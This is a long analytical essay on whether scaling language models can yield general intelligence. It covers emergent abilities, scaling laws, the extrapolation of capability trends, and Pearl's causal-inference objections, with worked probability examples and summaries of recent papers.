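Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The examples that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reproduce include following a logical argument and understanding figures of speech. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues added in 2023 that the cases people find striking are sharp and unpredictable. Scores stay near zero across a range of model sizes, then climb steeply at a size that nobody foresaw. Believers in scale often cite such jumps as a reason to expect more, but the jumps are of little use in a forecast because nobody can predict them.

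Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps in performance come from how researchers score the models. In a ten-step task where any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Task length with even odds of success |
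|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |

If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, its success rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 11% to 90%. A researcher who records only whole-task success will see only the larger increase. At 50% per step, the model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which on most tests looks the same as having no ability.

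Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in arithmetic by the GPT models. When they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with edit distance, which counts how many tokens separate an answer from the correct one, the apparent jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on image tasks by changing only the metric. The all-or-nothing score is still valid. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit right, so for that person the ability does arrive late and quickly. The finding helps forecasters because accuracy per step can show progress in small models long before whole-task success does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the right metric would make emergent abilities predictable, but say that finding one is hard, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

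### How well loss predicts ability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that scaling laws predict perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which hardly matters to users. Users care about what a model can do, and the two know of no regularity that guarantees new abilities at the next scale. They lean towards the view that language models do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If they are right, adding more text stops helping once the data contain every kind of task they ever will. They see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AGI.

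Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2024 they cited low scores on benchmarks that test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known benchmark of this kind. The score does not show that scaling pretraining was the cause, since developers had by then changed their data and added reinforcement learning.

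Defenders of the scaling hypothesis recognized that they could not predict a model's abilities from its loss. Gwern asked in 2020 what a model would gain if its loss fell another 30% below GPT-3's, and answered that he did not know and that, as far as he knew, nobody did. He may also have overstated the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He put it at about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated the first figure with base-2 logarithms, while the second comes from a formula that appears to use natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3 and the drop about a quarter. If so, GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss than Gwern thought, which makes them more impressive and the relation between loss and ability even less certain.

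OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems, which shows that ability is sometimes predictable. In the 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found a regular, predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. When a forecast based on small models fails, however, larger models may still have improved.

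In a 2026 post, Millidge offers an explanation based on his experience of training models, though he warns that some details may be wrong. A model learns whatever its data contain, starting with the most common patterns. If trained on raw web text, it will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before difficult mathematics. At first, its abilities all improve together, because the web includes some code and mathematics. But at larger scale, further gains in predicting web pages add very little to the ability to solve new problems.

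Developers can avoid much of this by choosing text that resembles the work they want done, so that a smaller model can learn the useful patterns. Millidge thinks this is why some tiny recent models outperform huge ones from a few years earlier. He adds that nobody now trains Chinchilla-style models on ordinary web text, and that this kind of scaling has played a fairly small part in recent progress.

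Comparing losses can mislead when the data change, and developers have kept changing the data over the past few years. According to Millidge, hard mathematics often has a lower loss than a stranger's blog, because a proof follows from its premises while the blogger may mention anyone or change the subject at any moment. A developer who replaces blogs with textbooks could therefore see the loss fall before the model had become any better at either. When the kind of data stays fixed, lower loss tends to bring broader ability, but how much depends on how closely the data match the tasks.

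### Whether a perfect predictor could exceed its corpus

Millidge argues that even a model whose loss had fallen to its floor would not be superintelligent, because a perfect predictor of internet text produces internet text. He imagines asking such a model to complete the sentence "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Even if the model had somehow worked out a solution, that solution would be the wrong prediction. The problem is unsolved and people constantly write that it is, so the most likely continuation says something similar.

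A cleverer prompt does not help much. A user might tell the model that the text comes from a textbook of 2050, but on today's internet that claim mostly appears in discussions of prompting and on eccentric forums. Training a model to answer questions changes the character whose words it predicts, but the new character isn't omniscient either. Millidge argues that better prediction makes a model more truthful for a long while, but eventually only makes it imitate people's mistakes more exactly.

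Defenders of scale reply that the text contains more than its authors knew. Millidge quotes the writer Janus, who holds that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by the structure of the world that all its texts jointly imply, not by the ability of its most capable author. Text also provides much indirect evidence about the thinking that produced it, and a model that reproduced human thinking would have something like general intelligence. Millidge considers this possibility open. He writes that models should be able to derive new knowledge by combining existing knowledge, though they seem surprisingly poor at it given how much text they were trained on. They may contain discoveries that no ordinary prompt brings out, because a prompt specific enough to do so might contain most of the answer.

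A perfect predictor can sometimes outperform the people it learned from. Suppose 70% of the people who write down the answer to a certain sum get it right, and the rest make scattered errors. The predictor will give the right answer a probability of 0.7. If it samples from its probabilities, it will be wrong as often as they are, but if it always gives the most probable answer, it will be right every time. This works only when the right answer is already the most common one, so it cannot solve a problem that nobody has solved.

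The argument that the training corpus limits a model's ability is a strong objection to the idea that pretraining alone could produce superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to general intelligence, if that means only being able to do what competent people already do.

It also has less force once a system learns from its own attempts. Millidge describes reinforcement learning as repeated prediction on data that keep improving, because each round favours the attempts that scored well. This is limited by how well attempts can be judged, since nobody can reward an ability they cannot recognise. He sees no obstacle to going far beyond human performance where checking is perfect, as in much of mathematics. Amodei's doubt about novels and Mars missions concerns the same limit, although he says gains on checkable tasks already spread to tasks that are hard to check.

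The forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that developers have been scaling the wrong thing. On this view, a model trained on a static dataset learns P(X | Y), while a system that acts needs P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own actions, and progress should continue once models learn to predict those consequences. A commenter replied that this is a bet on a new method rather than more scaling. People who ask whether scaling has stalled want to know whether more of the same will keep producing progress, and the old method's results are weak evidence about a new one.

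### Whether the hypothesis can fail a test

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that are both called the scaling hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. Researchers could refute it by finding that loss had stopped falling, but few people would care about it without a link to ability. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. It doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or at what scale, so no result can refute it, because proponents can always say that a still larger model will gain whatever ability is missing.

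Gwern's essay is open to this criticism because he wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, the scale at which GPT-3's new abilities would appear. But the hypothesis does not depend on unpredictability. A supporter can choose a smooth metric and publish a forecast before training starts, much as OpenAI did for programming problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and test them on several metrics.

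Dated forecasts can also be tested, although they test more than scale. If no "country of geniuses" exists by 2036, Amodei will have been wrong or unlucky. If one does exist, the cause might be better data or better training objectives, both of which are on his list of seven ingredients. Because his version of the hypothesis includes so many ingredients, we would learn little from a correct forecast about which of them mattered.

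Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure the right thing, which weakens the inference from many abilities to general intelligence. People's scores on different reasoning tests correlate, so a few scores roughly predict the rest. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold in language models, so a model's IQ score may mean very little. Sutskever illustrated the problem to Patel by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, which might explain how a model can excel on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

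### Extending capability trends directly

Some forecasters measure what successive models can do, rather than their loss, then fit a curve to the results over time and extend it. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the best model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and this length doubles every six months. A month's work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour, so the model's successors would reach it in 3.7 years if the trend held. If each doubling took a year, they would reach it in 7.4 years.

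The method avoids the uncertain conversion from loss to ability. It also captures every source of progress at once, including better data, reinforcement learning and better software around the model. Because it combines these sources, it does not explain why the trend should last. Narayanan and Kapoor call such extrapolation baseless, and point out that a trend line does not show when it will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades until the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and did little for overall performance. Aeroplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s, mainly because buyers came to value fuel efficiency over speed.

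A forecaster therefore needs a separate reason to expect the trend to continue. One possible reason is the arithmetic of multi-step tasks. When errors are rare and independent, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing. In the table of step accuracies, cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. If developers keep cutting the error rate by a constant fraction each year, task length will grow exponentially. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish even longer tasks. But growth will stop if some errors never go away, because instructions are ambiguous or a task needs knowledge the model lacks. With a permanent error rate of 1% per step and no repairs, it would stop at 69 steps.

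Test scores can also keep rising for a reason that has little to do with general ability. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests on which they want a new model to look good. If so, scores would keep rising as long as developers kept building training tasks that resemble the tests, and a forecaster who extended the trend would be predicting the developers' effort as much as the models' intelligence.

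## The case that passive data cannot supply causal structure

Pearl's objection to these forecasts would stand even if every trend in loss and test scores continued. It concerns what a learner can infer from its data, so it applies even to a perfect predictor.

### Two versions of the argument

Pearl ranks deep learning with textbook curve-fitting, on the lowest level of his hierarchy. Some researchers thought this unfair, because deep learning tries to avoid fitting its data too closely. He replied in 2018 that "the nature of our objective function does not matter", because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, can answer only questions about association. On this view, replacing next-token prediction with a more sophisticated objective would not help if the new objective also used only the observed data.

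In one of Pearl's examples, a seller cannot tell from its sales records what doubling a price would do, because it may have charged more in the past only when demand was strong. Pearl allows an exception if the seller can exactly reproduce the market conditions of an earlier price rise.

Pearl repeated his conclusion in January 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. According to StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a summary of the episode, he thinks AGI needs breakthroughs in causal reasoning that more data and compute cannot provide. Another summary, from Summify, reports his view that language models summarise what people have already worked out and put online, rather than discovering models of the world themselves. The blog New Savanna reproduced a February 2026 social media post, accompanied by a clip of Pearl, that used hospitals as an example. According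 to the post, language models never receive hospitals' data on the effects of treatments, only what doctors wrote about them, and those doctors already had ideas about how disease and treatment work. These are secondhand summaries, so the 2018 paper is a better guide to his exact claim.

The hospital example also raises a different problem from the one Pearl described in 2018, in which the learner has data but no causal assumptions. Here the learner has plenty of other people's causal assumptions but lacks the data to check them.

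Kevin Mitchell (2023), a neuroscientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *Free Agents*, a book on the evolution of free will. He argues that Y can follow X regularly without being caused by it, as night follows day. The only way to know whether X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens, and a passive observer may never see that case. He concludes that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data, and that a system must be able to act, either as a robot or as software in a simulated environment, and see how the data change in response.

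Mitchell's condition is stricter than Pearl's. A computer that reads the results of a randomised trial has data that Pearl's methods can use, but it fails Mitchell's condition because it has not acted on anything. Mitchell's reasoning does not support this stricter condition, because it implies only that somebody has to prevent X, and that person can tell others what happened. He also goes too far in calling intervention the only way to know, since the right causal assumptions can sometimes replace it.

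Mitchell allows for simulations, which raises another problem. In Pearl's terms, a simulator is a structural causal model that programmers have written. A system that acts in one can discover its rules, but those rules describe the real world only as well as the programmers understood it.

Even acting does not answer every causal question. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example that can be put in terms of a pill. Suppose half of all patients recover only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't. In a trial, half of the treated group and half of the untreated group will recover, just as they would if the pill did nothing and recovery were a coin toss. The trial can't distinguish a pill that decides every patient's outcome from one that decides none, because the difference is in the counterfactual, what would have happened to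 the same patient under the other treatment.

### Three explanations of the same data

The gap between seeing and doing appears with only two variables. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and are equal in 80% of cases. Both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs in 10%. At least three mechanisms could produce these figures:

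- X causes Y. A coin toss sets X, and Y copies X 80% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise.
- Y causes X. A coin toss sets Y, and X copies Y 80% of the time.
- A hidden cause, H, drives both. A coin toss sets H, and X and Y independently copy it about 88.7% of the time. They agree when both copy H or both fail to, which happens in about 80% of cases (0.887² + 0.113²).

| Mechanism | Y is 1 when someone sees that X is 1 | Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1 | X is 1 when someone sets Y to 1 |
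|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden cause drives both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8 only if X causes Y. Under the other two mechanisms, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.5.

A language model trained on a long list of such pairs would have an irreducible loss of 0.69 on X, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 0.50 on Y given X. These values are the same under all three mechanisms. A model that reached them would have learned everything the list contains and would still have no basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.5. More pairs would only make the 80% estimate more precise. An experiment that set X to 1 a hundred times would settle the matter, because Y would be 1 about 80 times if X causes it and about 50 times if not.

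*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives the general argument as a short proof by contradiction. Suppose some procedure takes only the observed probabilities and always returns the correct answer about an intervention. Given the figures in this example, it would have to return both 0.8 and 0.5. No procedure can return both, so no network, however large or flexible, can always answer correctly from the observed probabilities alone.

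Thomas uses this argument against the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world more similarly as they grow because they are converging on a single statistical model of reality. He argues that even if they are converging, several causal structures would fit that shared model equally well. He also suspects that the similarity comes from training the models in similar ways.

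Observations do narrow the range of possible answers. In 40% of cases, X and Y are both already 1, so setting X to 1 would change nothing. In another 10%, X is already 1 and Y is 0. The probability that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.9. More observations of the same kind can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

The example also leaves out the names of the variables, which a language model usually has. If X were rain and Y a wet pavement, the model could determine the causal direction from other text, including reports of experiments.

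### The causal hierarchy theorem

In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues proved that this problem is typical, not peculiar to two variables with such symmetrical figures. For a given structural causal model, a higher level of the causal hierarchy "collapses" into a lower one if every model that matches that model on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. An analyst could then work out the higher-level answers from lower-level information alone. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, among all structural causal models over a given set of variables, those for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

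Without further assumptions, observational data almost never determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and experimental data almost never determine the answers to all questions about counterfactuals. "Almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero: they are possible, but their probability is zero. Similarly, if a computer picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random, 0.5 is a possible result, but the probability of picking exactly 0.5 is zero.

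*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the theorem as showing that observational data are almost never sufficient to answer all questions about interventions, though they may still answer some.

The theorem also depends on the condition "without further assumptions." *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) repeats this condition, then describes neural networks that are given assumptions in the form of a causal diagram. Such a network can estimate the effects of some interventions from observational data. The theorem therefore applies to any learner that lacks causal assumptions, whether or not it is a neural network.

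Whether a set has measure zero depends on the measure chosen, and the real world is not a random draw from the set of possible models. Ibeling and Icard proved a version of the theorem that replaces measure zero with meagerness, another mathematical notion of negligibility. It follows that no statistical test could verify that a collapse had occurred, nor could one verify any assumption strong enough to let an analyst generally infer counterfactuals from experiments. Their result holds even if the analyst knows the order in which the variables occur. In the two-variable example, knowing that X comes first would rule out Y as the cause of X, but would not rule out the hidden cause.

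Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner can generalise from examples without some assumptions. A defender of scaling might reply that neural networks evidently have built-in tendencies that suit ordinary prediction, so perhaps they also have ones that suit causes. Developers can check the predictive tendencies by testing a model on data it has not seen, but this test would not expose a wrong causal assumption, because the three mechanisms in the example predict new pairs equally well. The mistake would show only after an intervention or some other change in conditions.

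### Markov equivalence

With three or more variables, patterns of independence can reveal part of the causal structure. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. In the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃, V₁ affects V₃ only through V₂, so V₁ and V₃ are correlated but become independent once V₂ is known. The fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, where V₂ causes both of the others, and the reversed chain V₁ ← V₂ ← V₃ produce the same pattern.

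Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent, so no test of independence can distinguish them. They can still imply different effects of an intervention. Suppose each effect copies its cause 80% of the time, and a coin toss sets the variable that has no cause. Setting V₁ to 1 gives V₃ a 68% chance of being 1 in the chain (0.8² + 0.2²), but leaves the chance at 50% in the fork.

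A third arrangement is the collider, V₁ → V₂ ← V₃. Let V₁ be a flat battery, V₃ an empty fuel tank and V₂ a car that won't start. Flat batteries and empty tanks occur independently, but if we know the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely. The outer variables are independent but become dependent once V₂ is known, the reverse of what happens in chains and forks. Causal discovery methods use this difference to work out the direction of some arrows in a graph, but often leave others undecided.

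These methods usually assume faithfulness, which means variables are independent only where the graph implies it. The assumption would fail if a drug raised blood pressure through one route and lowered it by exactly the same amount through another, because the drug and blood pressure would then seem unrelated. Ibeling and Icard cite a proof that, for any given graph, such exact coincidences have measure zero. Near-coincidences are more common, and in a limited sample they can look exact.

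### What assumptions can buy

The adjustment formula for severity of illness is one case of a general method. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for choosing which variables to adjust for, given a causal graph. The chosen variables must together block every path between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action, and none of them may be an effect of the action. If no variables meet these conditions, an analyst can try the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting a question about an intervention as a question about observations. This rewriting is impossible if the assumptions are too weak.

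The hidden-cause example shows how much the estimated effect depends on the graph. Suppose the records now include H. Among cases where X is 1, Y is 1 about 88.7% of the time if H is 1 and about 11.3% if H is 0. H is 1 half the time, so adjusting for H weights these two rates equally and gives 50%, the correct effect of setting X to 1.

Suppose instead that H is a step between X and Y, in the chain X → H → Y, with each variable copying the one before it 88.7% of the time. This chain is Markov equivalent to the fork and, with these numbers, produces the same records. Adjusting for H again gives 50%, because it blocks the route by which X affects Y, but the right answer is now 80%. The analyst needs to know whether H is a common cause of X and Y or a step between them, and the records do not contain that information.

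Another assumption concerns noise, the part of each variable that its known causes do not explain. Ibeling and Icard report the known result that observational data are enough to learn the whole causal model if each effect is a linear function of its causes plus noise, no variables share a hidden cause, and the noise is non-Gaussian (it does not follow the bell curve).

Suppose, for example, that X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and Y is X plus an independent error with the same range. When an analyst predicts Y from X, the errors have the same spread for every value of X. When the analyst predicts X from Y, the spread depends on Y. If Y is 2, X must be 1, but if Y is 0, X could be anywhere between −1 and 1. This unevenness is a sign that Y is not the cause. With bell-shaped noise, the spread would be even in both directions and would no longer indicate which variable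 is the cause.

Data from several environments can also help, even if the learner does not act. Suppose X causes Y, and Y copies X 80% of the time in each of two cities. X is 1 in 50% of cases in the first city and 90% in the second, so the reverse relation differs between them. When Y is 0, X is 1 in 20% of cases in the first city and 69% in the second. If only one mechanism differs between the cities, the relation that stayed the same runs from cause to effect. Richens and Everitt similarly note that changing a cause also changes the distribution of its effects, so training data from an altered environment can in principle reveal which variable is the cause. The learner still has to assume that some mechanisms stayed the same.

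### The kernel obstruction theorem

The arguments so far concern information missing from the data. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) claim that language models can fail to identify the right causal graph even when the data contain enough information to do so. They call this failure fundamental and say that larger models and more data will not fix it.

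Their kernel obstruction theorem covers any model that scores a candidate answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If two candidates have nearly the same features and the weights cannot be too large, the two scores must be close:

score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how much the features of the two candidates differ. If B is 10, κ is 1 and δ is 0.0001, the gap cannot exceed 0.14. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the description of a graph gets longer while the part that distinguishes the right answer does not. For a graph with d variables, they estimate that δ is roughly 1/d² or less, so the largest possible gap shrinks roughly as 1/d.

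The inequality is sound, but it is not specific to causation. It would apply equally to two long contracts that differ only in the word "not".

Whether Roy and Parbhoo's theorem applies to real language models depends on whether training is "lazy", meaning that it reweights a model's features but barely changes them. This is a good approximation for some very wide networks. Other networks learn new features as they train, and one that learned to represent conditional independence could easily tell the two candidates apart. Roy and Parbhoo apply the theorem to fine-tuning, training on people's preferences and learning from examples in a prompt. The theorem does not rule out pretraining producing the necessary features, so their claim that scale makes no difference goes further than their proof.

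Their illustration also fits badly with their definitions. They define a near-miss as two graphs that are not Markov equivalent but produce nearly identical statistics. Their main example is a chain and a fork, which are Markov equivalent, although the paper states that they are not. No method could distinguish them from independencies alone, so the example illustrates the older limit and does not support the new one.

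Roy and Parbhoo's proposed remedy has a related weakness. Their method prompts a language model with yes-or-no questions about what would change under particular interventions, and a separate program combines the answers to choose a graph. Nobody carries out the interventions, and the model's answers are based on the same description of correlations. The proof that the method works assumes that these answers are right more than half the time. Nothing in the description supports that assumption for a chain and a fork with unnamed variables.

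Roy and Parbhoo tested the method on an extended version of Corr2Cause, a benchmark on which a model judges whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. This version has 18,000 test items with 7 to 24 variables. The correct answer to every item is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Their best system scored 86% in one of the paper's tables and 83% in another, while a fine-tuned model scored 35% on the largest graphs. These scores measure how often each system rejects a claim, so they are not evidence that any of the systems can recognise a causal relation that does exist.

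### From the theorem to a forecast

The causal hierarchy theorem is a much firmer basis for Pearl's case, but it does not mention general intelligence or scaling. The conclusion that scaling will not produce general intelligence needs four premises:

1. Scaling gives a system only more observational data and more compute to fit them.
2. Without causal assumptions, such data do not determine what interventions would do.
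3. The system has no other source of correct causal assumptions.
4. General intelligence requires causal knowledge that the system could not get in any other way.

The theorem establishes the second premise. Critics can dispute the first by pointing to recorded experiments and to reinforcement learning. They can dispute the third because text is full of causal claims, and because a network's design makes it favour some explanations over others. Those preferences might happen to suit real-world causes, but good prediction alone would not be evidence that they did.

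Pearl supports the idea that general intelligence needs causal knowledge by comparing evolution with human invention. Natural selection took millions of years to give eagles and snakes their superb vision, while people took barely a thousand to build eyeglasses and telescopes. He attributes the difference to a mental model of the environment that people could imagine changing to see what would happen.

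Mitchell points out that animals have to act sensibly in unfamiliar situations with limited experience, time and energy. He suggests that these pressures may drive them to learn general causal principles. Both arguments make it plausible that causal knowledge helped intelligence develop in living things, but they don't rule out another route for a machine with far more data and energy than any animal.

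Thomas defines AGI as a system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit, and he holds that explanatory knowledge must support reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals. The need for causal models follows directly from this definition, but under a less demanding one it would have to be argued for separately.

### What robust behaviour would prove

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that one kind of ability does require a causal model. In their setting, an agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on some of its variables. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.

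The theorem covers local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, and random mixtures of them. For almost all decision problems of this kind, if an agent chooses perfectly under all these interventions, its choices are enough to work out the full causal graph of the variables that influence the payoff, and the probabilities attached to that graph. The agent must therefore have learned this causal model, at least in the sense that its behaviour contains the same information.

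A simplified case shows how a causal model can be extracted from behaviour, as in the proof. An agent bets on the value of Y in the two-variable example without seeing X or Y. It knows that someone will set X to 1 with probability p and will otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.8p, so the agent should switch its bet from 0 to 1 once p passes 62.5%. Under the other two mechanisms the probability is only 0.5p, so the agent never has a reason to switch. An observer could therefore learn whether X causes Y by watching whether a perfect agent switches its bet as p increases.

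Agents with low regret must have learned an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An AI system would need the same knowledge to do as well, however it was trained.

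The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. People fall well short of this, so human-level general intelligence may require only part of the causal model. The proof also does not cover decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe it fully. The agent pursues goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

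√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 501 sub-goals must still have a model accurate to within 0.1, so even an agent that usually fails at such long tasks must have an accurate model.

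An observer can recover the model by giving the agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues, since a capable agent tends to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities accurately on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model.

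Such a model is predictive but not fully causal. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can know exactly how its actions affect both without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that achieving new goals in a familiar environment requires less knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Ryan Greenblatt's definition of general intelligence includes adapting to new situations, so it requires more causal knowledge than a definition limited to familiar work.

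Critics of scaling can combine these theorems with the causal hierarchy theorem to conclude that a system cannot be robust to every intervention if its training data and built-in assumptions do not determine the causal structure of its environment. In Richens and Everitt's example, a classifier that has to keep working after its environment changes must learn whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. It can't learn this if both possibilities fit the training data equally well. They add that training may reward a causal model without making it possible to learn one.

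Defenders can also use these theorems, because the proofs hold for any method of training. If a language model copes with a wide enough range of interventions, it must have learned a causal model, and critics cannot explain its success as mere association. Its training data or built-in assumptions must then have supplied the causal information that Pearl expected to be missing.

It would be hard to show convincingly that a model had learned the causal relations among a set of variables. Researchers can test only some of the possible interventions, and they would have to choose ones whose results do not appear in the training text, since the model might remember any that do. Success on these tests would support only the conclusion that the model had learned some of the relations.

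## The reply that written records already contain experiments

Pearl's argument against scaling assumes that a larger model receives only more observational data. But in scientific papers, bug reports and repair manuals, people also describe what they changed and what followed, so a model that passively reads these texts learns from other people's interventions.

Scientists also state causal conclusions outright. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper about using language models to choose experiments, argues that models learn how writers phrase causal claims. Those phrasings match real causes because the writers understood the causes.

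### What a report of twenty trials is worth

In the two-variable example, X and Y are equal in 80% of cases, and three mechanisms explain this equally well: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden cause drives both. Suppose a reader gives each of them a probability of one third, then finds a report by someone who set X to 1 twenty times and saw Y come out as 1 sixteen times. If X causes Y, the probability of a particular sequence with sixteen successes and four failures is

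0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.000045

Under the other two mechanisms, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability of the same sequence is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. The result is therefore about 47 times more likely if X causes Y. Because the three mechanisms started with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(X causes Y | report) = 47 / (47 + 1 + 1) ≈ 96%

The other two mechanisms share the remaining 4% equally, because telling them apart would require someone to set Y. The reader took no action but learned something that a million more observed pairs could not have revealed.

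The calculation gives this answer only if the report is honest, it is typical of the trials people ran, and the reader knows it describes an intervention.

| What the reader learns | Probability that X causes Y |
|---|---|
| In an honest report, someone set X to 1 twenty times, and Y was 1 sixteen times | 96% |
| The same report, but one author in ten would have invented exactly these figures whatever the truth | 59% |
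| A hundred teams each ran twenty trials, and at least one team saw Y come out as 1 sixteen times or more | 53% |
| X happened to be 1 in twenty cases, and Y was 1 in sixteen of them | 33% |

Selective publication does so much damage because, with a hundred teams, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets sixteen or more successes even if X has no effect. The counts in the last row are the same as in the first, but nobody intervened, so all three mechanisms predict them equally well and the reader learns nothing about which is true.

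Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether small language models can distinguish interventions from observations. Xun built artificial worlds in which a hidden cause made X and Y move in opposite directions, although raising X raised Y. A model with 25.7 million parameters received four records from a world and had to predict Y after someone set X to various values. Xun trained separate models for different kinds of record and tested each in the same 50 worlds. The model given four records of interventions on X got the direction of the effect right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4. The model given two records of interventions and two of observations got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19.

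The records of interventions were explicitly labeled, so the mixed set contained the information needed to discount the misleading correlation. In a small follow-up test, doubling the number of interventions in the mixed set did not solve the problem, but deleting the observational records let the same model get the direction right in seven of nine worlds. A version with 0.93 billion parameters also reversed the effect much more often with mixed records. Xun's models saw only short numerical records, whereas ordinary text often explains why a correlation is misleading. Still, the experiment shows that a model can receive evidence from interventions and fail to use it.

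Xun also reports that training on more questions about interventions did not make the model better at identifying the direction of an effect. That result is less informative, because in those tests the model was given only observational records from each world, and such records do not determine the direction of the effect.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

A reader can also learn how to run experiments from records of them. Lampinen and colleagues argued in two steps that a learner could become a scientist by studying other people's experiments. Suppose the training data show an expert who sets each variable in turn, sees what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. The learner can easily copy the experiments, because they follow a fixed routine that works on any system of this kind. Carrying out the routine on an unfamiliar system gives the learner all the information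 it needs about that system's causes. In principle, it can also learn by imitation to use the results to choose a good action.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this argument in a task with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new set of causal links with new strengths. The agent had five moves to experiment, then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating the recorded actions of an expert program. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect, although the two could correlate through a common cause. At test time, the main influence on E ran through D. The trained agent still earned close to the best possible reward, although an agent that had only memorised which variables affected which in training would have had no reason to use D to raise E.

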